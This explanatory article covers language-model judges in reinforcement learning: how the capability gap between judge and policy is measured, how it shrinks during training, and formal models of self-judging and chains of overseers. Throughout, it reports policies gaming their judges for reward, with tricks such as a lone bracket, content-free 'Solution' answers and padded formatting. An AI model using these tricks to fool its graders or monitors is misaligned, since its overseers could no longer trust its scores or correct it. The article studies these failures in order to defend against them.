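# Keeping an AI judge more capable than the model it trains

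## What the gap between judge and policy is, and what threatens it

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A short program can score answers to a mathematics problem with a known result. No such program exists for a summary of a long document or a piece of open-ended research, and human graders are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a second language model to score these. The second model is called the judge, or the verifier if it only checks correctness. The model being trained is called the policy.

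Judges make mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit those mistakes for reward. One proposed protection is to choose a judge much more capable than the policy. How much this helps depends on what "more capable" means and on whether the judge remains more capable as the policy changes with each training step.

### From scores to training

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, describes training runs small enough to follow in full. The policy has 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and is trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. At each step it samples eight answers to each of eight problems. The judge sees a problem and one answer, but not the correct result, and is asked whether the final answer is correct, Yes or No. The more strongly the judge favours Yes, the higher the reward.

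The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), then compares the eight answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and changes the policy's weights so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. Wang's judge is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change. The update does not use the correct result.

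Dividing by the standard deviation gives an accepted answer more weight when few others in its group are accepted. If a yes-or-no judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer lands √(7(1 − q)/(8q)) standard deviations above the average. That is about 2.5 when the judge accepts one answer in eight, and about 0.5 when it accepts six. A lone accepted answer therefore has a large effect on the policy, even if the judge was wrong to accept it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) saw policies exploit their judges only on hard problems, where an undeserved acceptance is often the only reward in its group.

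### Reward hacking

In one problem from Wang's runs, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy worked out each child's number correctly, in clear sentences, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, scored the answer 0.82 out of 1. Over 150 training steps, the share of the policy's answers to held-out problems that the judge accepted rose from 66% to 78%, while the share that were correct stayed at 61%. When Wang instead rewarded the same policy with ground truth, a trusted record of the correct results, accuracy rose by about five points, so the recipe could teach this policy some arithmetic.

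This is reward hacking, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines as exploiting flaws in how the reward is produced to collect more reward than the designers intended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives a stricter definition in which the true objective must get worse while the score rises, so flat accuracy would not count. The wider sense, a score that rises through the judge's errors instead of through better work, applies whether the true objective stays flat or gets worse.

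The 2018 paper also distinguishes reward gaming, where the policy exploits errors in the scoring, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the scoring process, for instance by bypassing the reward model. A better judge helps against gaming but does little against a policy that can bypass the judge.

### Why a large gap should help, and what the argument assumes

The idea is about as old as the modern literature on AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested turning the reward function into an agent that looks for attempts to game it, and said this agent would have to be "more powerful (in a somewhat subtle sense)" than the one it rewards. The reasoning is that a stronger judge makes fewer errors, and a weaker policy is less likely to find those that remain.

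Lyu and colleagues combine these two halves by multiplying the rate at which the policy produces a trick by the rate at which the judge accepts it. They call the result the trick's exposure, since the policy can only learn a trick if both happen at least sometimes. With 256 answers per training step, a trick that the policy produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 1.5 undeserved rewards per step. They planted 14 tricks, such as answering with a lone bracket or with the words "Thought process:", in the fine-tuning data of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and trained it against seven judges. The policy began exploiting tricks in 12 runs, each time starting with the one that had the highest exposure. Before the tricks were planted, 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers were of this kind, and three control runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation within 300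 steps. This is decent evidence for the second half of the argument, at least for small policies and crude tricks.

The first half is shakier, because developers usually measure a judge's error rate on ordinary answers, and training moves the policy away from those. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. The argument for a large gap therefore assumes that the policy stays among answers the judge can score reliably. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a verifier with 97.9% accuracy on the policy's own answers was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from had 93.3% accuracy and was exploited in one of three. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a single bracket as a correct answer to 63% of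 the problems, compared with 13% for the original model.

A policy can fool a judge that is much more capable than it is. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on factual questions, using OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o as the judge and including the reference answer in the judge's prompt. Around step 400, the policy began to fill its answers with headings, bullet points and sections titled "Key context". On questions outside the training data, GPT-4o then marked 31.3% of the policy's answers correct, although only 6.7% contained the reference answer. This happened in one run out of 16, and it has not come back since Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one. The case gives little idea of how often judges fail despite a large gap.

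Even a more capable judge may fail when the policy has information about its answer that the judge lacks. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, gives the example of a policy that solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands in only part of its solution. The judge is smarter and can solve the puzzle too, but its own solutions mostly differ from the policy's, and it cannot tell whether the part it was given belongs to any complete solution.

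### Measuring the gap

The capability gap is how much more capable the judge is than the policy at a given task. It is negative when the policy is more capable. Researchers measure the gap in several ways, which do not always rank two models in the same order.

Parameter count is the easiest measure to look up. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares a new base model (a pretrained network before any further training) of 284 billion parameters with an older one of 671 billion. The smaller model scores higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, by 68.3 to 65.5, but lower on the MATH collection of mathematics problems, by 57.4 to 60.5. If the older model judged the newer one, which of them was more capable would depend on the subject.

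Skill at judging is closer to what matters. A common measure is AUC, the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so that 0.5 is guessing. Wang measured it before training for 12 pairings, among them these:

| Judge | Policy's parameters | Judge's parameters ÷ policy's | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 billion | 15.5 | 0.885 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 billion | 16.4 | 0.842 |
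| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5 billion | 14.9 | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 billion | 6.3 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.0 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5 billion | 0.39 | 0.702 |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge matches a Llama judge more than twice its size. It does worse on the larger policy's answers than on the smaller one's, so AUC depends on both the policy and the judge. The last two rows suggest that solving and judging are separate abilities. Qwen3-0.6B solves 58.5% of the problems and Qwen2.5-1.5B solves 60.5%, but Qwen3-0.6B has a slightly higher AUC. Wang computed no margin of error for this difference in AUC, which may be noise.

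Wang expresses the gap as a single number, the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy at solving problems. The gap is 1.49 for the 7-billion-parameter judge with the 1.5-billion policy and 2.40 for the 3-billion judge with the 0.5-billion policy. The formula can rank pairings, but its zero point means little, because a judge that guesses at random would score about +0.7 against a policy that solves a third of the problems.

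A judge can also be accurate overall and still be easy to fool. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges ten answers without content, such as a colon or the word "Solution", along with the correct reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B scores 94.3% on VerifyBench, a standard test of verifiers, while the 7-billion-parameter version scores 89.1%. Yet the larger model accepted the empty answers 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for the smaller one. A developer who chose between them by size or benchmark score would have picked the one that is easier to exploit in this way.

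Elo ratings, which come from chess, estimate capability from wins and losses. If the judge has rating J and its opponent P, the judge's expected chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((P − J)/400)), so a 400-point lead gives the judge odds of ten to one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a general rating, based on votes on a public chatbot site, from a rating at one particular task. In the paper's model, the task rating stays flat until a system is good enough to take part, then rises with general ability, then levels off. How steeply it rises varies a great deal between tasks and between the two sides of a task. In the paper's debate game, the judge's rating rose with general ability and the debaters' did not, whereas in a game about hidden flaws in computer code, the attackers gained far more from general ability than the inspectors. A developer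 therefore has to convert a lead in general Elo into a lead at the particular task before using it to assess a judge.

### The gap at the start of a run and at its end

The measurements above were each taken at a single point, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gap through training at Google DeepMind. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, usually means training on a judge's scores. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the held-out mathematics problems on its own. The policy, from the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that. Trained only on the judge's scores, it rose to 72.6%, which took the gap in solving skill from slightly positive to about minus six points within a single run. It then got worse as it learned to exploit the judge. With ground truth as the reward, the same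 policy reached 77.3%. The team's blog post of the same title suggests that hacking takes over because convincing a judge is often easier than solving the task.

A judge's advantage also shrinks between runs as the models it judges improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on the answers of older, weaker models and tested the same judges on the answers of newer, stronger ones. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell by between 0.9 and 6.2 percentage points in all nine combinations of judge model and training method.

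### Where a judge's advantage can come from

A larger network is the obvious source of the gap between judge and policy. Within each of the three model families that Wang tested, the trained policy fooled the larger judge less deeply, but across families, size was a poor predictor of how deeply a judge was fooled.

The judge can also use more computation per verdict, by reasoning at length before it decides or by voting several times. Results so far are mixed. When Kenton and colleagues took away their judge's reasoning and capped its replies at fifty words, the policy hacked it faster. When Zhao and colleagues added reasoning and a vote of five, false acceptances of empty answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter judge but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

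Training a small model specifically as a judge can let it judge as well as a much larger one. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 opening sentences of model answers, labelled them all as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted almost no empty answers and scored as well on VerifyBench as a 72-billion-parameter model without this training.

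The judge may also have information that the policy lacks, such as a reference answer or a view of the working behind the policy's answer. But a reference answer doesn't help if formatting distracts the judge from comparing the policy's answer with it, as GPT-4o's failure in Su's run shows. Finally, another model can help the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained their policy to play a second role, as a critic that argues against the answer before the judge decides, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Unlike most other sources of the judge's advantage, this help can improve along with the policy.

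Developers can also change how the policy is trained so that the judge needs less of an advantage over it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a penalty that restrains the policy's updates. On GSM8K, a weaker judge with the penalty gave the same result as a stronger judge without it.

### Three threats

The first threat is a shared base model. If developers build the judge and the policy from the same pretrained network, the judge is no larger than the policy and may well share its misconceptions, so that it approves the errors the policy tends to make. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, for tasks that are hard to check, the policy network already acts as the judge, scoring answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and that reinforcement learning improves its answering and judging together. DeepSeek describes the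 scoring as highly robust. Such a judge has to rely heavily on the generation–verification gap, which is how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them.

In principle, repeated training rounds make this worse. In self-rewarding training, a model scores its own answers, learns from the scores, and then scores the next round with its updated weights. If it rewards an error in one round, that error can affect how it judges the next. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

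The third threat arises at the frontier, when the policy is about to become the best model available and no stronger judge exists. Kenton and colleagues consider it natural for developers to use the previous generation of models to judge the next, which means accepting a negative gap for most of the run. Such a judge can still benefit from longer reasoning, specialised training and hidden information, but any model that could help it is either also older or a copy of the policy it is supposed to check.

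## Mathematical models of a model that judges itself

A model that judges itself can learn only from its generation–verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made that gap measurable in *Mind the Gap*. Researchers have since tried to predict how it changes over repeated rounds of training.

### What a model gains from its own verdicts

Write J(f) for the accuracy of a policy f, the share of its answers that ground truth marks as correct. A judge g scores each answer, and a weight function w turns the scores into weights. The reweighted policy f[w(g)] gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to f(y | x) times the weight of y. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy that reweighting adds:

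gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f)

If a model judges itself, f and g are the same. The simplest weight is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, which discards the rejected answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and accepts 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 48 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 86% of the kept answers are right and the gap is 26 points. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, however good the model was at solving.

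The definition also covers reinforcement learning. If training maximises the judge's score minus β times a penalty for moving away from the current policy, the best new policy is again a reweighted version of the current one, with w = exp(score/β). One round of training raises accuracy by at least the gap minus the error in reproducing the reweighted policy.

A policy that is right 99% of the time can gain one point at most. Song and colleagues therefore also compute a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement. They measured both on GSM8K with 21 base models, sampling 128 answers per problem and one verdict per answer. In one method the score is the probability that the model gives to the word "Correct". In another the model writes a short justification and then a score from 1 to 10. These are the results for one model family, Qwen-1.5, in percent:

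| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap, one-word verdict | Gap, written score | Relative gap, written score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | −5.6 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32 billion | 70.3 | −2.0 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

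With written scores, the relative gap grows roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, apart from a dip at 7 billion parameters. The absolute gap shows no such trend. Larger models remove a larger share of their remaining errors but gain only about two points. One-word verdicts give erratic results, and using them made the 14-billion-parameter model worse.

Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, because judging requires a minimum ability to reason and follow instructions. But their smallest Qwen-2 model, also with 0.5 billion parameters, gained 3.4 points with one-word verdicts when it kept the best-scoring answers to each problem, though it lost 6.6 points when it used a fixed cut-off instead. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar failure in a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters. Small models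 often failed to recognise correct solutions, and their feedback turned some correct solutions into wrong ones. But the same paper cites successful self-improvement at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so there is probably no single size at which the gap appears.

The gain also depends on the task and on whether the model can check answers to it. A computer can check a 4-by-4 Sudoku grid almost instantly, but most of the language models gained nothing from checking their own solutions. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17 points from its own verdicts, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing.

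When Song and colleagues used different models as judge and policy, the gap grew with the judge's pretraining compute and shrank with the policy's. A judge smaller than its policy did not always produce a positive gap. These results directly support using a judge much more capable than the policy, but they cover only a single round of filtering, not sustained training of the policy.

The trend with pretraining is less certain for the models that developers use as judges. It disappeared when Song and colleagues tested the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 21 models that had been trained further after pretraining, and found that those trained to reason at length gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. They gained more from judging the answers of other model families. This may be because these models already check their work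 while solving problems, in which case reasoning training closes much of the gap before any self-judging begins.

### Repeated rounds

Song and colleagues then trained each of four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on the answers it had accepted, and repeated the process with the updated model as judge. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast at every size. When the 7-billion-parameter model gave one-word verdicts, the gap disappeared after one round.

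The models also lost variety. The chance of getting at least one correct answer rose for a small number of samples but fell for a large number, because training had removed some correct answers that were already rare. Keeping a stronger judge fixed did not prevent this. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the frozen 72-billion-parameter model as judge also settled on wrong answers that the judge accepted. The policy kept its variety when ground truth replaced the judge.

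Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this levelling-off with a pair of equations. They measure ability by uncertainty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer. Solver uncertainty, U_s, is the average uncertainty of one sampled answer per prompt. For verifier uncertainty, U_v, the model samples 16 answers per prompt, scores them, discards those with low scores, and picks the remaining answer with the lowest uncertainty per unit of length. U_v is the average uncertainty of these picks. Lower values mean higher ability, and neither measure uses ground truth.

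The gap is G = U_s − U_v. Sun and colleagues assume that it drives both abilities, with a strength proportional to how far G lies above some final level G∞:

dU_s/dt = −αk(G − G∞)

dU_v/dt = −βk(G − G∞)

Here t counts passes through the training data, k sets the strength of the drive, and α and β say how strongly solving and judging respond to it. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = −(α − β)k(G − G∞), whose solution is an exponential decay from the starting gap G₀:

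G(t) = G∞ + (G₀ − G∞)e^(−k(α − β)t)

Over the whole run, solver uncertainty falls by α/(α − β) × (G₀ − G∞). This predicted limit of self-improvement depends on the gap at the start, G₀, and on how much judging improves during the run.

To illustrate the limit, suppose a model solves 50% of problems, while the answers it picks as a judge are right 70% of the time, an initial gap of 20 percentage points. In each round, its accuracy as a solver rises by half of the current gap, and its accuracy as a judge rises by a tenth of it.

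| After round | Solver | Verifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 69.6 | 73.9 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 71.8 | 74.4 | 2.6 |
| Limit | 75.0 | 75.0 | 0 |

Each round multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The solver gains 10 + 6 + 3.6 + … = 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25 points in total, more than three quarters of them in the first three rounds. It would gain only 20 points if the verifier did not improve too.

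In general, if the solver gains a share s of the gap and the verifier a share v, the gap is multiplied by 1 − s + v each round, so it shrinks whenever v is smaller than s. If the two are equal, the gap stays at 20 points and the solver gains 10 points every round until it reaches the top of the scale. So for the gap to keep producing improvement, judging must improve as fast as solving. In the equations, a gap can also remain at G∞, but learning has stopped by then.

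Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so their equations cannot be used to determine whether the verifier could improve as fast as the solver. DeepSeek tried to achieve this in DeepSeekMath-V2 by training the verifier further as the prover improved. In the example, if the verifier gained three tenths of the gap per round instead of one tenth, the solver's total gain would double to 50 points.

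The equations also imply that, for the same starting verifier, a weaker solver finishes ahead, because a wider gap makes the verifier improve more. If the verifier still starts at 70 but the solver starts at 40 instead of 50, both end at 77.5 instead of 75. There is no obvious reason why real training should work this way, so it would be unwise to use the formula to choose a starting model.

### How well the equations fit

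Sun and colleagues trained three small Phi models and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on their own selected answers for ten passes through the data. Exponential curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Accuracy usually rose. Phi-4-mini, for example, went from 30.3% to 45.1% on the training problems of the MATH collection. The fit confirms that progress slows smoothly, but it is weaker evidence that the gap causes the progress, since many processes that level off would fit an exponential about as well. Sun and colleagues call the approach phenomenological, meaning that the equations describe the curves without deriving them from how networks learn.

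For most pairs of model and task, uncertainty and accuracy had a strong negative correlation, but for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH the correlation was slightly positive, at about 0.17. After several passes its accuracy fell along with its uncertainty, and Sun and colleagues suspect that the model had selected wrong answers in which it was confident. On GSM8K, the answers that the Llama model picked as verifier became less accurate than its ordinary answers after eight passes, so its gap measured by accuracy turned negative.

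In these equations, outside help is a one-off improvement in the verifier. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. As the equations predict, results were similar whether the help came early, late or evenly spread. Compared with self-training alone, the help raised Phi-4-mini's score on MATH by 1.2 points and the Llama model's by 3.4. On GSM8K, it raised Phi-4-mini's score by 0.1 points and lowered the Llama model's by 0.8.

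Noise in the verdicts is another reason to expect limited gains. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) derives a condition under which a training step improves a model on average. If the model's only check is a prompt to judge whether its own answer is correct, its verdicts are typically about as noisy as its answers, and the expected gain is near zero or negative. Combining several verdicts can help. When Song and colleagues kept only answers that passed three kinds of check, the gap of the largest Qwen-2 model was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check.

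### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic result in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, proving that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. However, their reward is the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to an answer, whereas in many actual self-rewarding runs the policy writes a verdict.

In each round of their setting, the policy writes two answers to each of n prompts, and training fits a new policy to the differences in reward. The theorem is about the policy's own most probable answer to a prompt, y*. After T rounds, with high probability, the share of prompts on which the policy gives y* a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

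1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

leaving out logarithmic factors. The number κ₀ measures how unsure the policy is at the start: it is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the top answer, so it equals 2 if every top answer has a probability of 50%. The constant c is the lowest probability that the top answer has on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest lead, in log-probability, of the top answer over the runner-up. The proof takes for granted that both stay above zero throughout the run.

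The second term in the brackets represents the influence of the starting policy, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With 10,000 prompts per round and c = 0.01, each round divides it by about 3.3. What remains shrinks as 1/√n. Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round can fail badly with a low-confidence starting policy, so repeated rounds are essential in this setting.

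But the theorem does not involve ground truth, so a policy can satisfy it by becoming confident in its most probable answers, right or wrong. With the training penalty β set to 1, the ideal update squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. If a policy starts by giving a wrong answer a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, the wrong answer rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, which is progress by the theorem's measure. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds do not fit an external true preference. Their result shows why such training can stabilise, but it explains rising accuracy only where the policy's most probable answer already tends to be right.

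Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study a policy that earns reward when its answer to a problem agrees with another of its own samples. They define exploration as any part of the training that keeps the policy spread over many answers. They prove that if exploration is too weak, training from almost any starting point makes the policy settle on the answer that was most probable at first. Stronger exploration can keep the correct answer among the samples, but as long as it treats all answers alike, it cannot move a correct answer ahead of a wrong answer that is more probable.

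That analysis follows one problem at a time. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, accounts for all problems sharing the same network. With N training problems, the model's confidence on each grows at a rate proportional to 1/N, but a tendency shared by all problems grows at a rate that does not depend on N, so with enough problems the shared tendency dominates. The reward the model gives itself then approaches its maximum while accuracy falls, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem. In a small network, removing the shared tendency prevented this collapse, and restoring it caused the collapse. Models that were confident at the start did not collapse in the simulations.

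### Recognising facts

Self-judging seems to work poorly on questions of fact. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps below one point in every model they tested, including one that answered 41% correctly. Their explanation is that a model has either learned a fact or not, so checking its own answer adds nothing.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a large gap between models' ability to recognise facts and their ability to produce them. They fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them during training. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. Further training on unrelated facts damaged production much more than recognition. When the researchers changed an answer in the training data, the models switched to producing the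 new answer but accepted both the new and the old.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap on the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. More reasoning did not close the gap.

The two studies are consistent, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers to be checked, whereas Song and colleagues had each model check its own. If GPT-5.4 judged its own basketball scores with the same error rates, filtering would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%, because 40 right and 6 wrong answers out of every 100 would survive. But a model's own wrong answers are the ones it rates as plausible, so it may accept far more than 12% of them. If it accepts them as often as its right answers, the gap is zero, as on Natural Questions. The factual gap is therefore more useful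 to a judge that receives answers from elsewhere. Even then, the judge may keep rewarding outdated answers after its knowledge is updated.

### A policy that searches for errors

All of these measurements use answers that a policy gives before it has learned which wrong answers the judge accepts. The formula for the generation–verification gap shows why this matters. We can extend the earlier example, in which the model accepts 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, by making one answer in 100 a trick, meaning a wrong answer of a kind that the judge accepts 95% of the time. The other 99 are 60 right answers and 39 ordinary wrong ones. The policy then trains on the accepted answers round after round, with these acceptance rates fixed.

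Accuracy rises from 60% to 85% in the first round and peaks at about 97% in the fourth. By then ordinary errors have almost disappeared, but the trick becomes more common relative to right answers in every round, because the judge accepts it more often. Accuracy then declines and drops below 50% in round 24. The share of answers the judge accepts rises throughout, from 57% to 88%. The gap would have looked healthy at the start, at 25 points.

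Song and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they had models pick answers by knockout tournament. The gain per round generally shrank, because the answers left in later rounds were more likely to exploit mistakes in the verdicts. Reinforcement learning can go further than such filtering, because it can teach the policy to reuse a trick on other problems and make new tricks likely enough to be tried. The equations of Sun and colleagues have no term for this, since they track the policy's confidence, which can be high even when the policy is using a trick.

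If the judge and policy share weights during training, the policy may not even need to fool the judge to get a higher reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that the reward can rise either because the answers improve or because the judge becomes more lenient, and the training objective does not distinguish between the two. In a run without safeguards, the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points over 400 steps, to well below the policy's starting score. The paper calls this failure "always-yes collapse" because the judge ends up approving almost everything.

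A formal result suggests that no judge can rule out such errors completely. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats models as computer programs and the judge as a procedure that must accept or reject each proposed update in finite time. If the proposals can adapt to the judge, no such procedure can both accept every update that improves the program and reject every one that doesn't. Hiding the judge from the proposer does not change this. The proof concerns programs of unlimited complexity, so it gives no estimate of how often a real judge would fail. If the number of proposals is limited and the test is bounded, exhaustive checking can judge every update correctly, but only by the score the test measures, so it does not protect against reward hacking.

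## Mathematical models of successive judges, and the limit for the best model

A developer can avoid having a model judge itself by using a stronger model as the judge. This stops working when the training run aims to produce the most capable model yet. If the run succeeds, the finished policy is more capable than every earlier model, including the judge, so it must overtake the judge during training. If the policy starts 3 points below the judge on some scale, improves at a constant rate and finishes 4 points above, the capability gap (judge minus policy) turns negative 43% of the way through. Switching to another existing model partway only delays this, because that model will also be behind by the end. Using a copy of the current policy as the judge gives a gap of zero.

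This limit follows almost from the definition of "most capable", but it covers only general capability and only training runs at the frontier. Many runs produce smaller models, including distilled ones, which learn from a larger model's outputs. On the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Nano scores 146 and the full GPT-5.4 scores 156, so the larger model could judge the smaller one with a lead of about ten points throughout training. Developers behind the frontier also have stronger models to choose from. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best model with publicly available weights at 160 and the two leading closed models at 171.

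A judge can also be less capable overall than the model it trains but better at the task in question. According to Singh and colleagues, developers often prefer to use small models with specialised training as judges, rather than general frontier models, partly because the small models are less prone to common biases.

### How far behind a previous-generation judge is

The obvious judge for a new frontier model is its predecessor. We can estimate how far behind it would be from the trend that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026 to 13 successive record-holders on its index, from OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024) to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). The record rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. At 14 points a year, a judge finished three months before the policy would be about 3.5 points behind it at the end of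 the run, and one finished a year before would be 14 points behind.

The differences between successive models from one developer are mostly small:

| Earlier model | Next model | Days between releases | Gain in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 84 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | 49 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 1.0 |
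| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 3.9 |

Several of these gains are within the margin of error, which is about two points either way for a single score. Releases are only six to twelve weeks apart, so the immediate predecessor may not be ready when a run starts, and the judge would then be either an older model or an unreleased one. A fair guess for the lag at the end of a run is 3 to 7 points.

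Epoch AI also revises its scores as new results come in, so only scores published together can safely be subtracted. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and GPT-5.6 Sol 162, a difference of four. By October, Mantell and Stewart reported a score of 169 for Astra. Subtracting Sol's earlier score from that would have given a lag of seven points.

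A seven-point lag is hard to translate into a difference in judging ability. The index has an arbitrary scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research group METR, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time. If that still holds, a policy seven points ahead of its judge can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long. But the index mostly measures how well models do tasks, and checking a long task may take much less skill than doing it.

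The lag also differs between subjects. In Lee's comparison, Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trails it by three in software engineering, so Fable would be the stronger judge of Astra's code if better coders were also better judges of code. A high score doesn't guarantee good work on a particular task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

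### A chain of judges

If every frontier model can only be judged by a weaker model, developers could try to extend trust in small steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and estimate how often it would succeed.

They start from games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. In symbols, a model's task rating E on either side of a game depends on its general Elo rating g, from the public chatbot site, as follows:

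E(g) = E₁ if g is below g₁

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂

E(g) = E₂ if g is above g₂

Between the two plateaus, each point of general Elo adds α points of task Elo. Engels and colleagues tested this shape by having models write programs for a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. The ratings were flat for the weakest models, then rose, and levelled off once models found the strategy, though the weaker models fitted the curve less well.

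In a chain, the developer divides the total deficit in general Elo, D, into n equal steps. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the overseers' chances of winning at each step. If α is 1 on both sides of the game and neither side reaches a plateau, this comes to

P(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − h)/400)]^(−n)

where h is the overseer's head start, meaning its lead in task Elo over an opponent of equal general ability. For a total deficit of 400 points, the formula gives these chances of success:

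| Overseer's head start | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 200 | 24% | 25% | 17% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 | 91% | 94% | 93% |

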